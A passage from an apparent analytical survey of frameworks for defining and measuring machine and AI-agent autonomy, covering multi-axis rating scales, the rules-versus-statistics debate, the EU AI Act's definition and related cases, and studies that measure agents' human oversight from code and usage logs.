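This calculation divides by the number of metrics, whereas an ordinary weighted average would divide by the total weight of 2.2 and give 7.1. As a result, a subtask with 10 on both metrics would score 11 on a ten-point scale. Huang and colleagues had not settled whether the weights should add up to a fixed total, and they allowed only weights of zero and one until someone wrote guidelines.

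Eighteen years later, *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) used eight axes instead of three. It rates a system from 0 to 5 on each axis and plots the ratings on a radar chart, which has one spoke per axis. The group is mostly at the University of York and is led by a different Porter.

| Category | Axes |
|---|---|
| System design | Underspecification (working without explicit instructions for reaching an objective); adaptiveness (coping with uncertainty and change, by preset tactics as well as by learning) |
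| Functionality | Breadth (range of task types); depth (number and complexity of steps) |
| Operating environment | Diversity; dynamism (how often, how fast and how much things change) |
| Operational independence | Independence from intervention; independence from oversight |

Eight axes with six levels each allow 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, profiles. The most useful innovation is to separate intervention from oversight, because a system may need almost no help from people while the law still requires someone to watch it. At level 0 for oversight, a person monitors the system continuously, and at level 5, people examine its records only after an accident or incident.

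Sixteen researchers and practitioners tried out the framework in two rounds. The aim was to find out whether it was usable and useful, not whether two people would give the same system the same eight ratings.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control, on a scale adapted from the driving levels. Efficacy is the ability to affect the environment. Goal complexity runs from a single direct goal up to the ability to generate new goals without limit, and generality is the range of tasks that the agent can handle. They rated four systems:

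| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy, but AlphaGo can affect only the result of a game. The other columns are useful because a regulator who saw only the first would treat the two systems alike.

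The efficacy score needs more care because it can double-count human involvement. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel obtain it from a grid of an agent's impact (constrained, intermediate or comprehensive) and its environment (simulated, mediated or physical). If each set is numbered 1 to 3 in that order, every score in the grid equals impact plus environment minus 1, except that agents that only observe get 0. "Mediated" means that the agent affects the real world only through people, who interpret its output or act on it. Putting a person between the agent and the world therefore lowers its efficacy as well as its autonomy.

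The grid also doesn't properly fit refund desk C, which pays customers real money without a human intermediary but doesn't touch physical objects. The same is true of most of what language-model agents do with tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe their grid as a heuristic that needs refinement, and it needs refinement most for cases like these.

### Goals multiplied by uncertainty

The most mathematical proposal comes from control engineering. In *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, Antsaklis (2020) argues that a system is autonomous only with respect to a set of goals and a set of uncertainties, just as a solution is optimal only with respect to some criterion and under some constraints. The system qualifies if it can reach all the goals under all the uncertainties without outside intervention. For example, a train in an airport terminal has to cope with varying flows of passengers, while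 a car in a city also has to cope with pedestrians, traffic lights and other drivers.

If G is a measure of the goals, U a measure of the uncertainties and L the level of autonomy, then:

L = G × U

Antsaklis also calls G "performance" and U "robustness", and suggests entropy, the standard mathematical measure of uncertainty, as one way to put a number on U. A further version uses I, a measure of the intervention that the system needs. He assumes that I × U = 1, so that a system which can handle twice the uncertainty needs half the intervention. This gives:

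L = G ÷ I

For example, a simple thermostat keeps a home comfortable only if the residents change the setting when they go out or go to bed. A smart thermostat reaches the same goal with less intervention, so its L is higher.

Some machines can be compared without numbers. If one machine reaches the same goals as another under all the same conditions and some further ones, it has more autonomy in Antsaklis's sense, whatever the units. If each machine can do something that the other can't, the formula requires values for G and U, and there is no agreed way to obtain them.

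Antsaklis's own example shows how much the formula's results depend on the values chosen. He applies the formula to the six levels of driving automation, with G fixed at 10 because the goal is always to drive as well as a human. He first spaces the uncertainty values evenly, and later spaces the intervention values evenly instead, except at the extremes.

| Driving level | U | L = 10 × U | I | L = 10 ÷ I |
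|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 8 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 40 | 6 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 6 | 60 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 80 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 100 |

A level 4 car has four-fifths of the autonomy of a level 5 car by one calculation and one-twentieth by the other. Both calculations start with only the order of the levels, and both preserve it.

The formula also measures the intervention a system needs, which may be quite different from the intervention it gets. Version C might be able to settle every complaint correctly while a nervous shopkeeper still insists on approving each payment. It would then have a high L but low autonomy by the working definition.

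### Overlapping axes and borrowed weights

Profiles are most informative when the ratings stay separate. Adding the ratings gives a total that depends on how the axes overlap and how much weight each one gets.

Huang and colleagues admit that their axes overlap. A mission takes place in an environment, so heavy street traffic makes both more complex, and the working group considered merging the two axes. The designers of *INSYTE* likewise describe its depth and breadth as often intertwined. Overlap does little harm in a profile, but it distorts an average. If mission complexity and environmental complexity always change together, a plain average of the three ALFUS axes gives two-thirds of the weight to difficulty and one-third to human independence.

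The weights can also determine which machine ranks first. Huang and colleagues give three possible designs, each with scores for mission, environment and independence that add up to 15.

| Design | Mission | Environment | Independence | Plain sum | Independence counted twice | Mission counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| Y | 2 | 5 | 8 | 15 | 23 | 17 |
| Z | 7 | 2 | 6 | 15 | 21 | 22 |

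Design Y is either the most or the least autonomous of the three, depending on a weight that nobody has justified. The working group thought a single index was probably too simple and pointed out that an average can hide a fatal weakness. A vehicle with poor perception can't carry out complex tactics however well it plans them, so the lower score is the one to use in that case.

In *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Gyagenda and Roth (2023) take their weights from a scheme for describing human jobs, which assigns 50 per cent of the importance to skills, 25 to responsibility, 15 to effort and 10 to working conditions. They translate these into a robot's capability, reliability, responsiveness and environment. They reason that robots ultimately replace skilled workers, but it doesn't follow that the percentages for workers suit robots.

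Gyagenda and Roth also collect earlier formulas, which differ in what they count as well as in how they count it:

| What goes into the score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Level of automation of five steps in solving a problem: defining it (D), exploring options (E), selecting one (S), implementing it (I) and verifying the result (V) | (D + E + S + I + V) ÷ n, where n is the number of steps rated |
| How the system's actual behaviour at each of those steps compares with a standard | 10 × (sum of actual ÷ standard for each step) ÷ n |
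| Human effort | Effort integrated over performance, area and time |
| How much the machine communicates with its controllers | C × (control bits ÷ total message size)⁻ⁱ × (contact time ÷ mission time)⁻ʲ, where C, i and j are constants |

The communication formula comes closest to measuring independence from people, but its score depends heavily on its constants. Suppose control messages make up a tenth of the traffic and the machine is in contact for a fifth of its mission. With all three constants at 1, the score is 10 × 5 = 50. Changing i to 2 raises the score to 500.

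These frameworks also don't work very well on real machines. Gyagenda and Roth describe an earlier study that applied ten of them, including the one from NIST, to six drones. Only four frameworks could classify all six drones, and only one of those did so unambiguously. Even that one failed to distinguish a drone that flew unsupervised from one that flew under supervision or by remote control, a distinction that is close to the minimum a measure of autonomy should make.

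A more basic objection is that some of the axes don't measure autonomy. Gyagenda and Roth's formula for reliability, for example, divides the variance that the task allows by the variance of the machine's actual errors, and gives zero if the machine exceeds the limit. If a car may stray from its line with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres and actually strays by 5, its reliability is 100 ÷ 25 = 4. At 11 centimetres it is zero. The formula is a sensible test of whether a car steers well enough, but better steering doesn't change how many of the car's decisions a person approves.

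Sources also differ on whether a system's surroundings affect its level of autonomy. An opinion article in VentureBeat, a technology news site, cites the NIST framework as showing that an agent that sorts files in one folder is less autonomous than one that works across the open internet, even if people supervise both equally. But in the framework itself, Huang and colleagues use "autonomy level" to refer only to human independence, and the other two axes supply the context. They originally called the combination of all three axes "levels of autonomy" too, but renamed it "contextual autonomous capability".

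A washing machine seems unimpressive because its job is easy and its surroundings never change. A profile can record both facts directly, without treating the machine as supervised. Difficulty and surroundings belong in the profile because they help show how much could go wrong, but they should not raise or lower the autonomy rating.

### The Autonomous Agency Scale

*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) combines several senses of autonomy in one profile. It rates systems from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions: thinking without a prompt, continuity over time, dealing with its surroundings, social behaviour, creative work, self-awareness and forming goals. Each system gets one set of ratings for when a user is engaging with it ("active") and another for when nobody is ("ambient"). Presgraves, an independent researcher, rated six systems.

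| System | Active average | Ambient average |
|---|---|---|
| Airi, an AI companion | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| Hermes, a task agent | 2.43 | 1.86 |
| Manus, a task agent | 2.43 | 0.71 |
| Claude Code, a coding agent | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| Siri | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT | 1.57 | 0.86 |

Airi's lead in the active column comes entirely from five of the seven dimensions. Airi, Hermes, Manus and Claude Code have the same active ratings on the other two: 4 for environmental agency, which covers the use of tools, and 3 for goal formation. The five where Airi leads include remembering earlier sessions, modelling people's emotions, keeping to consistent themes in creative work and defending an identity. A companion could do all of this while a person approved every message before it went out. No dimension records whether a person does so, and Airi's lead therefore may not reflect a large difference in autonomy.

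Presgraves acknowledges that he was the only rater, that he built Airi, and that he observed it for about eleven months but rated the others mainly from public documentation. He also warns that the averages assume equal steps between levels and equal importance for every dimension, and he prefers the separate ratings.

The division into active and ambient periods is worth keeping because it shows whether a system starts anything on its own, which other profiles miss. Refund desk C may handle every complaint without human help but do nothing on a night when no complaints arrive, because it only responds to requests. Presgraves tests for this with an "idle gap", a period with no user prompts, scheduled tasks or outside events. A system gets an ambient rating of 4 only if it still does something during the gap that comes from its own internal state.

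Airi is the only one of the six to pass, and its pass depends on whether the timer that wakes it at intervals counts as a trigger. Presgraves says it does not, because the timer only gives Airi the chance to run, and nobody could predict from it what Airi will then do. He accepts that a rater who rejected this reasoning would cap the affected ambient ratings at 2. There is some reason to reject it, since unpredictable behaviour need not be self-directed. A program that woke every hour and posted a randomly chosen line would be just as hard to predict from its timer.

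## Whether rule-based or statistical design makes a system autonomous

Many engineers call a machine automated if it follows written rules and autonomous if it weighs probabilities. Others ignore the mechanism and ask only which decisions people have handed over to the machine. The choice of definition affects which machines get close scrutiny. For example, a pressure-activated landmine is autonomous only under the second.

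### Written rules and best guesses

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (Cummings, 2017) defines an automated system as one that reasons by if-then-else rules and is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output. It defines an autonomous system as one that reasons probabilistically, making a best guess from its sensor data, so the same input can lead to different behaviour on different occasions. A driverless car, for example, has to estimate where every nearby pedestrian and cyclist will be in a few seconds and choose its path from those estimates.

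Cummings (2019), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, also distinguishes automated from autonomous systems by their data. Automated systems apply clear, repeatable rules to unambiguous data, while autonomous systems perceive an unstructured world, generate alternatives and decide under uncertainty. This distinction is still common, and Gaggioli, Bartolotta and colleagues (2025), in *Extended Creativity*, use much the same one to describe AI in creative work.

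*Automation and Autonomy* (Murphy, 2019), a set of slides for a robotics textbook, contrasts the two in four ways. An automated system carries out a ready-made plan, acts deterministically, is designed for a "closed world" in which everything relevant is known beforehand, and works with signals. An autonomous system generates new plans, acts non-deterministically, operates in an "open world" that its models only partly describe, and works with symbols (labels for things). A factory robot that repeats one movement on parts in a fixed position is on the automation side, while a robot exploring Mars is on the autonomy side because it can't wait for instructions from Earth.

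Cummings and Murphy use "non-deterministic" in different senses. Murphy means that a system is too complex for people to model deterministically, whereas Cummings means that its behaviour varies. A chess program can be too complex for anyone to predict and still always make the same move in the same position, which would make it non-deterministic only in Murphy's sense. Cummings and Murphy also disagree about rules. Rules that people write usually refer to labelled things, such as "customer" or "late delivery", and Murphy treats reasoning with labels as characteristic of autonomy.

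Cummings's own examples don't divide neatly either. She writes of "autonomous" drone navigation but also calls navigation "very rule-based", because the rules of traffic and the dynamics of the vehicle determine the best path. The Global Hawk, a US military drone, can land itself if it loses communication, which she classes as rule-based behaviour. But no person can intervene at that point, so the drone is about as autonomous as it ever gets under the working definition, which depends on whether a person decides or approves each action.

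### The landmine

Porter and colleagues define autonomy by the kinds of decision a machine makes. They compare two landmines, one that explodes under pressure and a more complex one that combines data from several kinds of sensor. They consider both autonomous because both decide, without an operator, whether the thing in front of them is a valid target. By a decision they mean only a selection among alternatives, which does not imply awareness, and the pressure mine has two alternatives, exploding and not exploding.

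This definition is broad enough to include mousetraps, and Porter and colleagues accept that. They don't suggest that simple devices such as pressure mines need revolutionary test methods. They wanted to cover every system likely to cause testers trouble, and they had seen the problems with contested labels. When the US military's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center asked weapons and equipment programmes to report whether they involved AI, none reported that they did, although the Center's own count was several hundred. Budgets or politics may partly explain this. But a programme that wants to avoid scrutiny can dispute whether its software is "really" AI much more easily than whether an operator picks the target.

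A definition of autonomy broad enough to include simple machines does little harm if a rating also records how much choice the machine has. A pressure mine, like an airbag, operates almost independently but has almost no choice in what it does. It also has very little ability to tell a soldier from a child. Excluding the mine for being simple would leave out a machine that is dangerous largely because nobody checks its target before it explodes.

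Antsaklis takes a position between the two. He agrees with Cummings that uncertainty matters, since engineers who knew everything about a machine and its surroundings could program every step in advance. But his definition deliberately doesn't specify how a machine handles uncertainty. The first aircraft autopilot dates from 1912, and ordinary cruise control uses feedback, with no machine learning, to hold a car's speed through hills and gusts of wind. Fixed equations can therefore handle some uncertainty, so a machine need not be statistical to operate in an uncertain world.

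### Two refund desks with identical answers

The refund desks offer a cleaner test than weapons do. Desk A follows rules that people wrote, and desk B uses parameters that a training program fitted to past cases. Suppose that each desk receives only the number of days since the purchase, from 0 to 365, and the price in whole euros, from 1 to 1,000, so there are 366 × 1,000 = 366,000 possible requests. An engineer refits B until it approves, refuses and passes to the clerk exactly the same requests as A, and then freezes its parameters.

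The shop then replaces A with B without telling anyone. B puts the same requests in the clerk's queue that A would have. Customers get the same replies, and the manager can overrule the same decisions in the same way. The desk still settles as many requests without a person deciding or approving them, so its autonomy hasn't changed.

B is both autonomous and automated under Cummings's distinction. B might calculate a probability of 0.93 that a clerk would have approved a request, and then approve anything above 0.9. This probabilistic reasoning makes it autonomous. But B's parameters are frozen, so it always gives the same answer to the same request, which makes it automated. Both labels apply because B reasons probabilistically without varying its behaviour, a combination the definition doesn't allow for.

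A supporter of the first view could reply that the desks differ in who made the decisions. The manager who wrote "thirty days" into the rules decided all of A's cases in advance, and A just carries those decisions out, whereas nobody decided on thirty days for B.

This is plausible for a rule that fits on one line, because the manager can foresee its results. But whether a system is rule-based or statistical doesn't determine whether the manager can do that. The manager could plot B's 366,000 answers on a chart, see the thirty-day limit and sign the chart, which would approve B's policy as fully as A's. A rule-based program, meanwhile, might contain ten thousand rules that forty people wrote over twenty years, with consequences that none of them foresaw. In each case the manager has approved a policy rather than a particular refund, and never considered the customer whose parcel sat in a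 depot during a postal strike and who wrote in on day 31.

### Whether a tester can predict the untested cases

A better reply is that a tester can predict A more easily than B. After trying 1,000 requests on each desk and reading A's rules, the tester can state what A will do with the other 365,000. Predicting B's responses from its parameters is much harder. Porter and colleagues make the same point about the two mines. Testers would measure the same thing for each, but they understand the pressure mine so well that they can work out much of its behaviour without testing it.

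The difference is real, but it lies in what the tester knows. Suppose the engineer now sends the tester proof that B always matches A. The tester can then predict B as well as A, although B's parameters and refunds have not changed. If autonomy depended on predictability, the proof would have made B less autonomous.

Some scholars make predictability part of autonomy. *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration* (Simmler and Frischknecht, 2020) uses two scales. The "automation" scale records who does what, and runs from a machine that suggests options to one that acts without telling anyone. The "technical autonomy" scale depends on four yes-or-no questions.

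| Level of technical autonomy | Can a user or observer trace the steps? | Does the same input always give the same output? | Does it learn from experience? | Can it draw on new sources of data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | No | No | No |
| 4 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 5 | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A self-driving car can be at the top of the automation scale but low on this one, if the same information always leads to the same predefined action. Desk A would be at level 1 and desk B at level 2, because B weighs the facts in a way the clerk can't follow.

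Simmler and Frischknecht have a good reason to record this, because it is hard to hold anyone responsible for a decision whose steps nobody can reconstruct. But whether the steps can be traced depends partly on who is trying to trace them. A software company could move desk A from level 1 to level 2 by refusing to show anyone its rules. Porter and colleagues report that commercial secrecy has already turned several otherwise transparent systems into black boxes for testers. Secrecy is a serious problem for accountability, but it would be odd to say it makes the software more autonomous.

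The shop may still have good reasons to prefer A. The engineer checked only prices up to €1,000. If the shop starts selling a €1,500 bicycle, anyone can read A's rules to see what will happen, while B will do whatever its parameters produce. The manager can also shorten A's limit to fourteen days by changing one number, whereas someone would have to refit B and check it again. These differences in safety and ease of correction would matter just as much if the clerk had to approve every refund.

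### Four distinctions that people run together

The argument over rules and statistics is confusing partly because it combines four distinctions, and a system can be on either side of each.

| Distinction | What it concerns | A case that breaks the usual grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Rules or fitted parameters | Where the behaviour comes from | Desk B, frozen, gives exactly the answers that A's rules give |
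| Deterministic or random output | Whether the same input always gives the same output | Desk A, with a rule that sends one approval in twenty, drawn at random, to the clerk |
| Fixed or learning in use | Whether past cases change later answers | Desk A, with a rule that blocks any customer after two false claims |
| Narrow or wide choice | How many actions and sequences are open to the system | A delivery planner that people wrote by hand |

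Four two-sided distinctions give sixteen combinations, and attempts to arrange them on one scale tend to leave some out. Desk A with its random spot checks has no level in Simmler and Frischknecht's table, because a clerk can trace every step but can't predict the draw. Level 3 in that table is neither deterministic nor adaptive, but Gaggioli and colleagues made it both when they adapted the scale. Level 3 therefore describes opposite kinds of system in the two versions, which suggests that randomness and learning have no natural order.

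A rule-based system can have far more options than a statistical one. Suppose people wrote all of the delivery planner: the delivery windows, a formula for the cost of a route and a procedure that searches for a cheap one. The planner always gives the same route for the same parcels and doesn't learn from one day to the next. With twelve parcels at twelve addresses, there are still 12! = 479,001,600 possible orders for the stops. The shop's spam filter has only two options, "spam" and "not spam", although a training program fitted its parameters to emails that people had labelled.

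Whether the spam filter or the route planner is more autonomous depends on how far each acts without a person deciding or approving each action. This can't be determined from the filter's use of a statistical technique or from the planner's decision space, which is about 240 million times larger. If a dispatcher has to approve every route, while the filter deletes emails that nobody ever sees, the filter is more autonomous. The planner is more autonomous if it sends its routes straight to the driver and the filter only marks emails for a clerk to check.

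Murphy's four aspects would put the planner partly under automation and partly under autonomy, because it generates new plans but acts deterministically. Murphy expects such mixtures and tells designers that they will probably use some ideas from each side.

Randomness is also a poor guide to autonomy. Desk C, the language-model agent that writes to customers and pays refunds, may choose its words partly by chance, as many language models do. If the shop turned the randomness off, C would answer the same complaint with much the same letter each time, and it would still pay refunds without anyone's approval.

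Technique affects what people are willing to delegate, which is why the first view seems natural. People wouldn't let a car drive itself through a city if it couldn't recognise pedestrians, and engineers get that ability from machine learning, not from lists of rules. Statistical methods have therefore made some kinds of autonomy practical. As Antsaklis puts it, "autonomy is the goal and intelligent means is one way to achieve it".

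### The EU's separate tests for autonomy and inference

EU law uses both views, for different purposes. The AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that is designed to operate with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (July 2025) explain how to apply this definition. They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

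The test of autonomy excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A program that needs someone to type in the data still passes if it produces the output by itself. Paragraph 19 explains that autonomy concerns a system's ability to interact with its environment, "rather than a choice of a specific technique". Refund desks A and B both pass. Learning in use is a separate matter, and the European Commission treats it as optional because the Act says only that a system "may" adapt.

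The technique used to build a system affects whether it passes the Act's test of inference. The Act's introductory text excludes systems that rest on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The Commission therefore looks at how people built the system, and accepts both machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The latter include expert systems, which draw conclusions from facts and rules that human experts supplied.

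The two tests aren't as separate as paragraph 19 implies, because paragraph 15 describes the capacity to infer as "key to bring about" a system's autonomy. If a system of fixed rules can't infer, then seemingly it can't be autonomous either, and technique would decide both questions. The guidelines are consistent only if "inference" has two meanings. Paragraph 15 uses it for the mere ability to generate outputs, which desk A has, while later paragraphs use it for building a system with particular methods.

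The identical-answers test gives awkward results here. The shop could build its desk in any of four ways and get the same answer to every request, provided its data had suitable columns.

| How the shop builds the desk | Is it an AI system? | Reason in the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| A short program with fixed rules | Probably not | Basic data processing |
| An expert system that reasons from the same rules | Probably | A knowledge-based approach |
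| Logistic regression, a long-established statistical method | Possibly not | The Commission links this method with basic data processing |
| A neural network trained on labelled past cases | Yes | Machine learning, like the Commission's own example of a spam filter |

Customers couldn't tell the four apart, and the clerk would have the same work to do in each case.

### Expert systems inside, a chess program outside

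The European Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the knowledge-based techniques that can make a program an AI system, but later in the same document it excludes a chess program that uses minimax, a search method.

A minimax program looks some moves ahead and uses a formula to score each position it could reach. It assumes the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose one move allows replies that lead to scores of +5 and −3, and another allows replies that lead to +1 and +2. The worst outcomes are −3 and +1, so the program plays the second move. A real program does this for very many positions, and its programmers often can't predict which move it will play.

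The Commission calls the chess program's method a "classical heuristic", meaning a rule of thumb for finding a good enough answer, and notes that the program doesn't need to learn from data. But the early expert systems for medical diagnosis that it includes don't learn from data either. It adds that heuristic methods may lack adaptability, but adaptability is optional, so lacking it can't be decisive. Elsewhere it treats many years of established use as a sign that a method is only basic data processing, but early expert systems are also decades old. Containing human knowledge doesn't distinguish expert systems from chess programs either, because a scoring formula that values a queen at nine pawns is human knowledge about chess.

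Lawyers writing in Data Protection Report, a legal blog, found no obvious logic in the examples when the Commission published a draft. Their best guess was that systems with complex rules counted as AI and systems with basic rules didn't, whoever had written the rules. That doesn't explain why the chess program was excluded, since it is far from basic. The final version kept both examples and also mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". The word "certain" avoids a contradiction with the expert systems that count as AI, but the final version doesn't explain how a manufacturer can tell which kind it has made.

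The Commission does warn readers not to apply the definition mechanically and says that no complete list is possible. It also says that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act, and a chess program is very unlikely to face any. The uncertainty matters more to banks and insurers, which often use logistic regression to assess credit or price policies. Data Protection Report advises companies to ask whether the Act regulates their use of a tool before asking whether the tool counts as AI. This order makes sense because the use is usually much easier to establish.

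The same lawyers suggest that the Act favours old methods because it may be aimed at new technologies whose risks people don't yet fully understand. If so, the test of inference is a rough substitute for the difference in predictability between desks A and B, which a regulator can reasonably care about. The test is still a poor guide to autonomy. The Commission confuses the two when it says that some excluded systems have a limited capacity to "adjust autonomously their output", because this brings autonomy back into a test that is supposed to be about inference.

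### Amendments and court cases since the guidelines

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change this definition, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes newer draft guidelines from the Commission on the classification of high-risk systems and the Act's transparency duties.

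The Court of Justice could address this question in two Bulgarian cases. In one, a telecoms company is suing a customer over unpaid bills, and the customer argues that the AI Act's right to an explanation covers the company's automatic fee calculation, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025). One question in the official notice, EUR-Lex's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), is whether consumers may learn which parameters produced their invoices. If the software only multiplies minutes by a tariff, the Commission's guidelines would class it as basic data processing, and the Act wouldn't apply.

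The other case is a dispute between two insurers, in which an expert witness used software to prepare a report. The software simulates a road accident from data that the expert enters, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026). The Bulgarian court asks whether a high-risk AI system can include a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence", as quoted in EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*. Because of the "or", a plain yes would cover even a simulation that runs entirely on fixed equations, which the test of inference is meant to exclude.

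The judges may never decide that point. EU Law Radar notes that the relevant high-risk category covers tools for judicial authorities, and an expert witness isn't a judicial authority. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) argues that neither case can yet succeed on the right to an explanation. The Court had not decided either case when he wrote in May 2026.

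## Measuring the autonomy a system has been given

How much autonomy people give a system is separate from how much it can handle. Researchers measure how much it has been given either by reading the system's design to find out when it has to ask a person, or by going through records of its use to find out how often people step in.

### Reading the code

A language-model agent needs a program around the model that passes its output to tools and feeds the results back. This program, which developers call orchestration code or scaffolding, also determines whether the agent waits for a person. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) rated the autonomy of ten applications by reading their orchestration code instead of running them. This is cheaper than a trial run and avoids the risk of the agent doing damage during one.

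All ten applications use AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. Cihon and colleagues chose five attributes that an inspector can look up in AutoGen code. Two of these, actions and environment, concern the agent's possible impact, and the other three concern human oversight. The last column of the table shows how many applications received lower, middle and higher autonomy ratings.

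| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Ready-made tools for specific actions | Can run any code | 0, 2, 8 |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | A container that shields the host computer | Open access to the internet and the host computer | 1, 2, 7 |
| Orchestration | Agents interact in a fixed order | Flexible order, limited number of rounds | No limit | 2, 5, 3 |
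| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user | 2, 1, 7 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs | 5, 5, 0 |

For each attribute, the inspector searches the code for particular settings. One setting, "human_input_mode", determines when an agent seeks human input. With "ALWAYS" the agent seeks it after every step, with "TERMINATE" it carries on until it receives a command to stop, and with "NEVER" it never seeks it. Another setting determines whether code runs inside a Docker container, which keeps the agent from altering the computer it runs on but by default still lets it reach the internet. If the code sets no limit on the number of rounds, the application gets the highest rating for orchestration.

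Three researchers scored the applications and reached a consensus. GPT-Academic and Langflow both got the highest rating for actions, environment and orchestration, but GPT-Academic always consults the user and Langflow never does. Someone who looked only at what the two can do would think them equally autonomous.

Under the working definition of autonomy, "human in the loop" is the most important of the five attributes. Actions and environment mainly describe the decision space and the damage an agent could cause. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, explicitly distinguishes the actions an agent's tools make available from its autonomy, which depends on how people have configured the system.

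The three researchers agreed fairly well. Their overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure like Cohen's kappa for more than two raters. It was 0.67 for orchestration and 0.65 for human involvement, but only 0.47 for observability and 0.30 for actions. The raters agreed on actions more often than a kappa of 0.30 might suggest. Eight of the ten applications ended up in the same category for actions, so raters who guessed in those proportions would agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). With that much agreement by chance, a kappa of 0.30 corresponds to agreement on about 78 per cent of ratings.

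### What an inspector can't find in the code

Some applications are hard to inspect because developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks, so the possible actions may be defined partly in code that the inspector doesn't think to check. Users can also build agents on the AutoGen Studio platform, with or without a container, and the platform's own code doesn't determine how autonomous those agents will be.

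An application may also contain several agents with different settings. Cihon and colleagues describe two applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, in which one agent consults a human but the agents doing the work do not. Their scoring rule gives mixed cases the middle rating for human involvement, yet the consensus ratings were the highest level of autonomy for Dream Team and the lowest for GraphRAG. Although the rule is fairly clear, someone still has to judge which agents matter.

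The setting also doesn't show how much an agent does between consultations. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that seeks approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that seeks it after every mouse click. It is under the working definition, because it takes more of its actions without approval. But a three-level rating can't show this difference, and the number of searches may depend on the user's question.

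Other facts about an agent can be observed only when it runs. It may behave unexpectedly in a complicated setting, adjust to a user's replies, or depend on an outside service that fails. Its actions may also change the conditions for its next ones. At the refund desk, an evaluator could learn from the code that version C, the language-model agent, must ask the clerk before each payment, but would have to observe the desk in operation to learn whether the clerk reads the requests.

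### Anthropic's records of use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) combines two kinds of records. Claude Code provides whole sessions, so the researchers could work out how long the agent ran and when people stepped in. The public API, through which other companies' software uses Claude, covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work. But Anthropic can't reliably link one API request to the next, so for the API the researchers examined a random sample of 998,481 separate tool calls.

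A turn in a Claude Code session begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and over several months it stayed between 40 and 55 seconds. The longest turns changed much more. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, while the number of users doubled by mid-February.

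At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among users with about 10 sessions.

Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise. Someone who approves every command can refuse a bad one and rarely needs to interrupt, whereas someone who lets the agent run has to stop it partway through. This is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. And people who dislike leaving an agent alone may have stopped using Claude Code before their 750th session, which would raise the share of automatic approval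 among those who remain.

### Why a long turn need not mean more autonomy

Turn length depends on speed as well as independence. Anthropic sells a fast mode in which one of its models produces output 2.5 times as quickly. If a 50-minute turn were spent entirely on producing output, the same work would take 20 minutes in fast mode, with the same choices and the same amount of supervision. Splitting a job among several agents that work at once also shortens the turn, while a slow set of software tests lengthens it without giving the agent anything more to decide.

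The mix of users and tasks also changes from month to month. The median may be stable because established users are delegating more while a growing number of beginners delegate little. Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy and doesn't try to separate these effects.

It nevertheless draws a fairly strong conclusion, that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. One argument is that better models can't fully explain why the longest turns got longer, because the increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. However, the published curve is a seven-day average, and users probably don't all switch to a new model or give it harder work on the first day, so even an increase due entirely to new models could look gradual.

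Anthropic also contrasts its 99.9th percentile of about 42 minutes with METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for one of Anthropic's models, but warns that the figures aren't directly comparable. METR's figure measures tasks by how long they take a human. An agent that did five hours of human work in 42 minutes would fit both figures and leave no autonomy unused.

### Autonomy scores from 1 to 10

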